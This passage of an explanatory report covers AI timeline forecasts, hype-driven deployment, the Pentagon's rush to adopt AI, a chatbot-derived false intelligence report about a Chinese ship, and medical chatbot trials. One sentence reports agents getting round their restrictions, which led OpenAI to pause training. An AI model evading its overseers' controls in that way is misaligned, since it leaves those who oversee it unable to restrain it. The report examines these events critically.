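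| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, two written tests and a video game | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | None | October 2032 |
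| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | AI programs better than the best engineer at an AI company | A scenario, not a median | March 2027 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart. They are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The gap was even larger in the previous edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. By comparison, experts and superforecasters who were given the same definition of AGI differed by only three years.

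Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. The median expert on the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 and so falls at about 2057. This date is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but quoting 2050 without the condition puts the panel's date for a 50% chance of AGI about seven years too early.

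Definitions can't explain the whole gap between the two forecasts, however. The panel's AGI needs no physical skills, while AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones such as plumbing. The panel's target should therefore be easier to reach, yet its date is eight years later. The panel also requires a product on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and a majority who agree that it qualifies, which may explain part of the difference. The rest must come from who answered and how they approached the question.

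Each group of respondents has its own bias. Portfolio reports a 10% response rate for the AI Impacts survey and says that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of the opposite bias, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

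O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions, because a median date hides how unsure and divided researchers are. In their own survey of 4,260 AI researchers, only 3% named a risk to humanity's existence when asked what worried them most. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10% or more. Both results can be true, since a person can take a 10% risk seriously and still worry more about fraud this year.

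AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. Three revisions in the same direction, two of them large, suggest that researchers were slow to take in new evidence. The revisions could also be partly due to luck or a change in who replied.

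### What sceptics said AI could not do

In March 2022, Gary Marcus published an essay in *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The title was wrong as a forecast of results. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the best models now do research-level mathematics.

The essay also argued, more narrowly, that deep learning works best where the stakes are low and rough results are enough, and that reliable systems would need symbolic methods as well. These claims have held up much better. Rabanser and colleagues found that models released as late as 2026 still often fail at tasks they have already solved. The best mathematical results rely on proof checkers, which are symbolic programs, though the systems that use them are still mostly the large neural networks Marcus criticised.

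Later that spring, Marcus made a more testable prediction when he offered Elon Musk a bet that AGI would not exist by 2029. He listed five things AI would still be unable to do by then. One was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and that prediction looks safe for now. Another was turning any proof written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that software can check. The 17 million lines of Lean behind the Riemann proof suggest, three years before the deadline, that this prediction may be wrong, although they cover only one proof and Marcus's test requires handling any proof.

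Yann LeCun gave a simpler example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you push a table, the object on top moves with it. He said no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023. People had discussed his example online by then, so the answer might have been in its training data, but models also handle many variations that nobody has discussed. LeCun's broader claim, that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, has held up so far.

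One reason for such misses is that single abilities can appear suddenly even when overall progress is steady. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers. Models became much better at this when people prompted them to work step by step. Anyone who tested the same models without that prompt would have underestimated them.

### What optimists said would happen by now

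In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, by March 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026. By November it was more than 90%, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The forecast 90% therefore arrived at least eight months late, even at a company that makes a coding agent and has good reason to use it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding, but that is still far from AI writing all code everywhere.

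Amodei was wrong about the date, but people who dismissed his forecast as absurd in 2025 were arguably further off. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does, since Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that releases rose far less than coding activity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". This forecast is hard to prove wrong because it says only "might". Programmers did start using agents widely in 2025. But that October, the best agent tested on ordinary freelance projects completed only 2.5% of them, so the forecast about company output was premature for most work outside programming.

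*AI 2027* is much easier to grade because it is so specific. It predicts a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Its authors didn't present 2027 as their median forecast, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the scenario came out. In February 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models that summer scored about 75%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on track.

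March 2027 is 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, those 23 months become 35, and the superhuman programmer arrives in about March 2028. This calculation is crude because the scenario expects progress to accelerate and the forecasters assessed their own scenario. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, to around 2030. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. It forecasts an "Automated Coder", which exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids the trouble with benchmarks, but outsiders would find it hard to tell when a company had reached that point.

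### How well the panels have done

The expert panels have also made short-term forecasts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

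The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than ten months even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months. The experts' forecast therefore implied that progress would slow sharply.

In 2025 the same panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%. Everyone had the same definition, so their disagreement was about AI. If the Riemann proof counts even though a mathematician steered the work, AI solved one of the problems about 14 years before the deadline.

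Such forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happened, an 81% forecast would score (1 − 0.81)², or about 0.04, and a 30% forecast would score 0.49. One event can't show which experts are better judges, because things with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

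### Is there a pattern?

People often sum up this history by saying that AI systems do well on tests sooner than sceptics expect and come into practical use later than optimists expect. The claim about tests has reasonable support, because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also seems to have set its forecasts for METR's tasks too low, and its members weren't selected for having been wrong before. The claim about practical use rests mainly on two statements by chief executives with products to sell. *AI 2027* doesn't fit the summary neatly, since its forecasts of test scores were also too early.

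Marcus, LeCun, Amodei and Altman have made hundreds of public statements between them, and people tend to keep quoting the ones that failed memorably, so a handful of famous misses can't show how often each person is right.

The kinds of claims people make may also partly explain the pattern. Sceptics tend to say that a system can't do something, which a single demonstration can refute. Executives tend to say that a change will spread through whole industries by a certain date, which requires thousands of companies to reorganise their work. So even if both groups understand the technology equally well, sceptics will often be proved wrong quickly, while the changes executives predict will often happen later than they said.

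A fairer test is to ask the same people for probabilities on many questions with set deadlines and score every answer, including the dull ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has been doing this since 2025, but its questions about AGI may take decades to settle.

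## Do inflated beliefs about AI cause organisations to deploy it too early?

If hospital managers act on a forecast that turns out to be two years early, they may give an agent a job it can't yet do. Critics of AI hype think mistakes like this are already common. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write that "Deployed AI systems often do not work." They describe a functionality assumption, the habit of taking for granted that an AI product does what its seller claims. They think even critics of AI make this assumption when debating whether a system is fair or explainable before anyone has shown that it works.

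Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people affected, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that hype sells software and gives managers an excuse to replace skilled workers with a poor imitation. Gary Marcus, in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), accuses AI companies of overselling unreliable technology.

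Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021. The cases all predate ChatGPT, and they can't show how common failure is because they come from a database of incidents and controversies. The paper sorts them into impossible tasks, bad engineering, problems that appear after deployment, and overstated or misrepresented abilities. Only the last category is directly about hype, since a product can break even if its seller describes it honestly. New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, a decision that is hard to blame on exaggerated accuracy claims.

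For hype to cause premature deployment in safety-critical work, three things have to be true. Decision-makers have to believe more about AI than the evidence supports. That belief has to drive their decision to deploy the system, rather than competition, costs or an order from their superiors. And the system has to be unfit for the role.

### Do managers expect too much?

In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reported that only 14% had seen a reduction a year later. The respondents may not have been the same in both years, but the forecast was more than double the reported result. Managers don't seem to have become more cautious, since 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year.

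Managers may also overestimate what AI has already done for them. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's full report on the later survey, 80% of respondents say AI has made them more productive. Only 37% say it has contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as the year before, although more organisations now use AI on a large scale.

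A survey of finance chiefs by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks found a similar gap, with perceived gains larger than actual ones (Fortune, 2026). The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) reports 603 responses in the main sample and 145 from additional surveys. According to Fortune, the researchers suspect that the gains are delayed, in which case some of the executives' optimism is premature but not wrong.

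Some sellers make false claims about AI. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases about deceptive uses of AI. One was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had never tested whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although a test on general text had found it 53% accurate, barely better than chance.

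A Texas case is closer to safety-critical work. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2024. Cases like these show what sellers claimed, but regulators don't have to prove that a particular buyer believed the claim or would have decided differently without it.

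Claims about the failure of AI can be exaggerated too. Many people quote a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, *The GenAI Divide*, as proof that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. The report draws on interviews at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public AI projects. It found that 20% of organisations had piloted a custom AI tool and 5% had put one into successful use, which is a failure rate of 75% among those that ran a pilot. For general chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, a failure rate of 20%. Success also depended on people reporting a marked and lasting benefit, which is a matter of judgement. The 95% figure is therefore very weak evidence about how often pilots fail.

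### How a belief can change a decision

Suppose a group of hospitals makes 1,000 medication errors a month. A new AI tool will either cut that to 800 or raise it to 1,200, and a six-month trial would reveal which. The hospitals can run the trial first and then use the tool for five years if it works, or they can start using it everywhere now, for five and a half years.

Let q be the probability that the tool works. Testing first prevents 200 errors a month for 60 months if the tool works and changes nothing if it doesn't, so on average it prevents 12,000q errors. Deploying at once prevents an average of 200 × (2q − 1) errors a month for 66 months, or 13,200 × (2q − 1) in total.

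| Probability that the tool works | Errors prevented by testing first | Errors prevented by deploying at once |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8,400 | 5,280 |
| 92% | 11,040 | 11,088 |
| 95% | 11,400 | 11,880 |

Testing first is better unless the managers can be about 92% sure that the tool works. If the evidence justifies only 70% confidence but a salesman persuades them to be 95% sure, hype will lead them to skip a trial they should have run and deploy the tool too early.

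By the same calculation, caution can also do harm. If the tool does work, waiting six months would allow 1,200 errors that it would have prevented, and some of those could kill patients. The calculation assumes that nobody would notice a bad tool without a trial. Close monitoring from the first day would make early deployment safer, and testing the tool in half the wards would reduce the harm from waiting.

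Managers might also skip the trial at 70% because a rival already has the tool or because head office has ordered them to use it. Correcting their belief about the tool would not then change their decision. Blaming hype for a decision therefore requires showing that better information would have changed it.

### What moves companies

The best survey evidence that expectations drive decisions comes from Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan, who asked 1,006 executives about AI and jobs and reported the results in *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026. About 60% said their organisations had already cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would do, including 21% that had made large cuts. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

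If the executives gave their real reasons, these answers are evidence that many companies act before they have results. But they may have cited AI because investors probably prefer hearing about it to hearing about weak sales. TechTarget (2026) reports that companies attributed more than 97,000 of the year's 127,000 technology industry layoffs to AI, but casts doubt on whether AI was the reason for all of them. Those attributed to AI also include layoffs meant to free up money for AI investment. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* quotes Sam Altman calling the use of AI as an excuse "AI washing".

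Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a clearer case, because the bank admitted its mistake. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot for customer calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and said it hadn't adequately considered all the relevant factors when it decided it didn't need the jobs. The bank acted on inflated expectations, but the mistake was discovered quickly and nobody's safety depended on the bot.

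Cutting jobs early doesn't seem to raise returns, either. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study by the research firm Gartner in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions didn't correlate with higher returns. In a Fortune article (August 2026), a researcher who analysed company results and millions of job reviews argues that layoffs worsen employees' view of AI, which is one of the strongest predictors of whether AI makes a company more productive.

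Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. One of its analysts said that hype was driving most of the projects at the time. The deadline for this prediction hasn't arrived, and a high cancellation rate could even be good news, because a company that tries an agent and drops it when it doesn't work, before relying on it, has avoided premature deployment.

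Executives can also respond to hype they don't believe. In a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents, 75% of executives said their AI strategy was more for show than for guidance, and the company describes growing pressure from boards. A vendor's survey is weak evidence, but a manager who doubts an agent may still deploy it to satisfy a board influenced by headlines. Hype is then partly to blame even though the manager's own beliefs are accurate. This makes the effects of hype hard to separate from those of competition, since companies often compete for the approval of people who believe the hype.

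### Why the Pentagon is in a hurry

Governments can have reasons other than profit to adopt AI quickly. The US Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January in which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race that will last for the foreseeable future. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

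Under the memo, the department must be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying them. Hegseth orders officials to remove whatever slows down experiments and deployment, including in testing, evaluation and certification. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Officials will rank projects by speed and impact. One of the seven leading projects develops agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

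Hegseth writes that models are getting "smarter and more robust every day", but he doesn't claim that they are reliable. His argument is about the harm that delay could do. In the hospital example, waiting six months leads to at most 1,200 errors. If waiting could lose a war, even a very unreliable system might be worth using. He could therefore know exactly how often the models fail and still give the same orders.

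But he may be overestimating what AI can do for an army, which would make delay seem more dangerous than it is. The memo doesn't estimate either risk. It says that AI will redefine warfare within a decade and treats any delay as dangerous. So inflated beliefs about how decisive AI will be could matter here after all. Nobody outside the department can test this without knowing what officials expect an opponent to gain.

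The memo does provide for some learning from experience. Project leaders have to demonstrate progress every month, and Hegseth wants troops to try new systems and report back within days. This feedback can reveal that an agent fails often, but it is much less likely to reveal an error that happens once in 10,000 uses. The unclassified text also sets no maximum error rate that a system must meet before troops rely on it. The policy therefore makes premature deployment more likely, whether or not the officials behind it believe the hype.

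Use of AI in the department has grown fast. About 80,000 people there used AI in December 2025, when GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, opened. By June 2026, 1.5 million did, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reports that the platform reached that figure in September, when the department's AI chief also dismissed calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

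Orders explain part of this growth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, quotes Hegseth telling every member of the department to use AI "every single day". The launch was so sudden that at least one senior army official wondered whether hackers had made the pop-up announcing it. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department's secretary tells leaders that carrying it out is "not optional". Hegseth's memo also bases future funding mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help, which gives offices a reason to use the tools whether or not they are useful.

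Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, has a simpler explanation. He says people already used AI at home and wanted it at work. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that he also believes the department had used too little AI. Both explanations can be true, but neither shows that staff know when to distrust the AI's answers. By June, 50,000 people, about 3% of users, had signed up for training.

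### Are they putting AI into dangerous jobs?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best argument that organisations mostly don't deploy AI too early. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because a new method has to become a product and then organisations have to change how they work. In a set of slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical fields to be especially slow, because failures there can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. They point out that many high-stakes predictions about people still rely on simple, decades-old statistical formulas.

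Adoption figures partly support them. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to summer 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's survey say their organisations use it, but the sample includes many large companies, whereas most US firms are small. The share of organisations using agents on a large scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Respondents most often report large-scale use of agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where a mistake seldom injures anyone directly.

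GenAI.mil also seems to be used mainly for office work so far. Michael's examples are writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress, and he said specialists still draw up target lists without AI. But he also said AI could help decide when to strike a target that someone else has chosen, which is much closer to a safety-critical role.

However, these figures describe the average organisation, and a few hospitals or military units could deploy AI too early while most wait. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss a system from the company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before an independent test published in 2021 found that it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after the doctor had noticed the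 problem. The system wasn't an LLM, but hospitals adopted it despite the caution that is supposed to protect them.

Organisations can also remove the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a sequel to their essay, lists regulation and the need to reorganise work among the "speed limits" on AI. Hegseth's memo orders officials to remove such limits. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a later Pentagon strategy based on the same view of delay, under which LLMs and agents would run on warships and with Marine units, even when their communications are jammed.

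A tool can also move from office work to dangerous work without anyone deciding that it should. A chatbot that drafts memos becomes safety-critical when an analyst uses it to assess a threat. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* relays CNN's account of such a case, in which a false report nearly led US forces to attack a Chinese ship. Hospital staff may also install programs that agents wrote, which a count of agents in hospitals would miss. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of healthcare respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could help them build it themselves, though only 47 people from healthcare answered and the software may only handle billing.

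### The cost of dismissing AI as hype

People who regard most claims about AI as hype can underestimate what agents are able to do. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called worries about losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature". In 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after agents got round their restrictions. An organisation that had dismissed such agents as science fiction would have had no plan for an attack by one.

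*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that they understate how much AI will change. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, they think new laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature, because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. But in the sequel, they warn that governments which fail to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society, may later have to resort to harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop the spread of AI altogether.

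An organisation can avoid both mistakes, because it needs much less evidence to prepare for a capable AI than to rely on one. A hospital that improves its defences against AI-assisted hackers loses only some money if the hackers never come. If it lets an agent prescribe drugs and the agent is unreliable, patients may die. Its managers can therefore sensibly treat a forecast of very capable agents as a reason to strengthen security and still refuse to let today's agents prescribe drugs.

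### How far the evidence goes

The cases differ in which parts of the claim they support.

| Case | Did someone believe too much? | Did that drive the decision? | Was the system unfit for a safety-critical role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank's voice bot | Yes, as the bank in effect admitted | Probably | It couldn't replace the staff, but the role wasn't safety-critical |
| Job cuts in anticipation of AI | Often, judging by McKinsey's surveys | Executives say so, but AI may be an excuse | Unknown, and few of the jobs are likely to be safety-critical |
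| Pieces Technologies' summaries | Texas alleged misleading claims, which the company denied | Unknown | The role affects patients, but the case didn't establish that the system was unfit |
| Epic's sepsis warnings | Probably, since hospitals used it before independent tests | Probably | Largely yes, but it wasn't an LLM |
| The Pentagon's AI strategy | Unclear | Hegseth's stated reason is a race | Mostly office work so far, with plans for combat |

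There is fairly good evidence that many managers expect too much from AI. The evidence that these expectations drive their decisions is reasonable for job cuts but much weaker for the Pentagon, where competition and orders could cause the same haste even if officials judged the systems' reliability correctly. The claim that hype has already put LLMs into safety-critical roles they are unfit for has the least support, because none of these cases establishes all three parts for an LLM. A stronger case would need records of what the buyers believed before they signed and evidence of how the system performed afterwards.

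## What has happened when LLMs were used in safety-critical work?

Evidence of how LLMs perform in safety-critical work comes from leaks, trials and small pilots. For each case, it helps to know what the LLM's role was, what evidence there was beforehand that it was fit for that role, what happened, and who noticed. In most cases so far, the LLM only gave advice and a person acted on it.

### The Chinese ship

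In spring 2026, during the US-Iran war, American commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September, reported that the claim had come from a chatbot and was wrong.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about raw intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii concerning the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, a format commanders are used to trusting, and circulated it. Armed troops prepared to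 board the ship, and aircraft took off. Officials looked more closely at the report only shortly before the operation, when they discovered the mistake and called off the boarding.

This account rests on four unnamed sources. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, two of them described the troops getting ready, and others confirmed that aircraft were in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", but Perfil says there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to fighting. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the command in Hawaii did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had not commented either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost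 led US to board China ship* (2026).

Nobody has published any evidence that the chatbot was fit to identify nuclear components. It is also unknown what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Hindustan Times reports that intelligence experts told CNN that tools and safety standards vary across the government, with no common rule for verifying the output. One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had happened elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. According to Știrile ProTV, several said that young analysts in particular tend to trust the tools too much, and some veterans complained of pressure to produce reports faster.

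The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows where it came from and may doubt it, but once the same claim is in a standard report, the reader can't easily tell which parts of it come from intercepted messages and which from a model's guess.

Even a very accurate chatbot would be dangerous in this role without a separate check, because nuclear cargoes are so rare. Suppose one manifest in 10,000 includes nuclear components, and a chatbot recognises that one and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 11 alarms, and ten of them will be false. The analyst may have had a good reason to ask about this particular ship, which would make a true alarm more likely, but somebody still needs to check the alarm against the original intelligence. Officials eventually did this, when aircraft were already in the air.

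Three Democratic senators have since asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter also mentions a strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform allegedly relied on outdated map data. The senators cite press reports for both incidents, so their letter doesn't confirm either one. It also doesn't establish that the platform used an LLM, and outdated map data could mislead any system or person.

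Official evidence is better on how the Pentagon checks its AI projects in general. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said the projects' requirements didn't follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the projects once they were in use. The division that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

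Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey also covered AI in general, not only LLMs. Still, it is worrying that three officials couldn't say whether their projects would have any monitoring, because monitoring is how an organisation finds mistakes that nobody caught in time.

### Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons

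The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is unusual because the seller said its own product was unfit for a role. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. In his January strategy, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

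In a statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. But he also said the weapons might prove critical to national defence, and that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote the same day that the department didn't want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. He said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

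Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who gets to decide whether LLMs are ready to control weapons than about whether they are ready. The Pentagon can argue that elected governments answer to voters for how they fight and software companies don't. Anthropic's best reply is that a use can be lawful and still premature. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore let a department whose leader regards delay as the greater danger decide when LLMs are ready.

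On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend another designation based on a different law. Both rulings were provisional and left open whether the government may punish a supplier for setting such limits. In September Engadget described the ban as brief. The senators who wrote about the Chinese ship accuse the department of harassing "a leading U.S. AI vendor", without naming it.

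The dispute produced no test results for LLMs in weapons, but it complicates the theory that sellers' hype causes premature deployment, because the buyer wanted fewer limits than the seller did. Anthropic may have gained goodwill from customers by refusing, but it risked losing a large government market.

### When patients ask a chatbot

Medicine has much better evidence, because researchers there are used to running trials. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested whether LLMs help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose a response, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o,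 Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with an LLM did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned the right condition among several others, they didn't always pick it. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

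Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another LLM. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not reliably predict where real people would fail. A company that tests its medical chatbot only on exam questions and simulated patients could therefore miss the problem.

The study has two main limits. The participants weren't ill, and someone in pain might describe it more or less carefully than a volunteer reading a script. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the trial measured whether people make better decisions with the chatbot than without it, which is what matters for this role.

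OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. The company said that more than 260 doctors had helped to develop it and that it was meant to support medical care, not replace it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it soon afterwards on triage, which means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine and presented each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. This gave 960 answers to compare with doctors' judgements.

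ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of its answers about emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to hospital at once. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if a friend or relative had said that the symptoms were nothing serious. It was also inconsistent in directing people to a suicide helpline, and did so less often when they described a specific method.

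The researchers chose the cases to find weaknesses, and a written case can't answer follow-up questions, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that the product fails half of the people who use it in an emergency. OpenAI's objection that the test didn't reflect typical use is fair, but Bean and colleagues' trial suggests that real conversations can make the results worse as well as better. This independent test also came after the launch, which is a problem because a patient who goes to bed with ketoacidosis after a reassuring answer from a chatbot has no way of noticing the mistake.

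### When an LLM checks a clinician

A study in Kenya had a much better result with one of the same models. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, and its AI Consult tool used GPT-4o to review clinicians' work during visits. The clinician examined the patient and entered notes, a diagnosis and a treatment as usual. The tool then showed green if it found no problem, yellow for minor advice, or red for a possible safety problem, which the clinician had to look at before going on. The clinician made the final decision.

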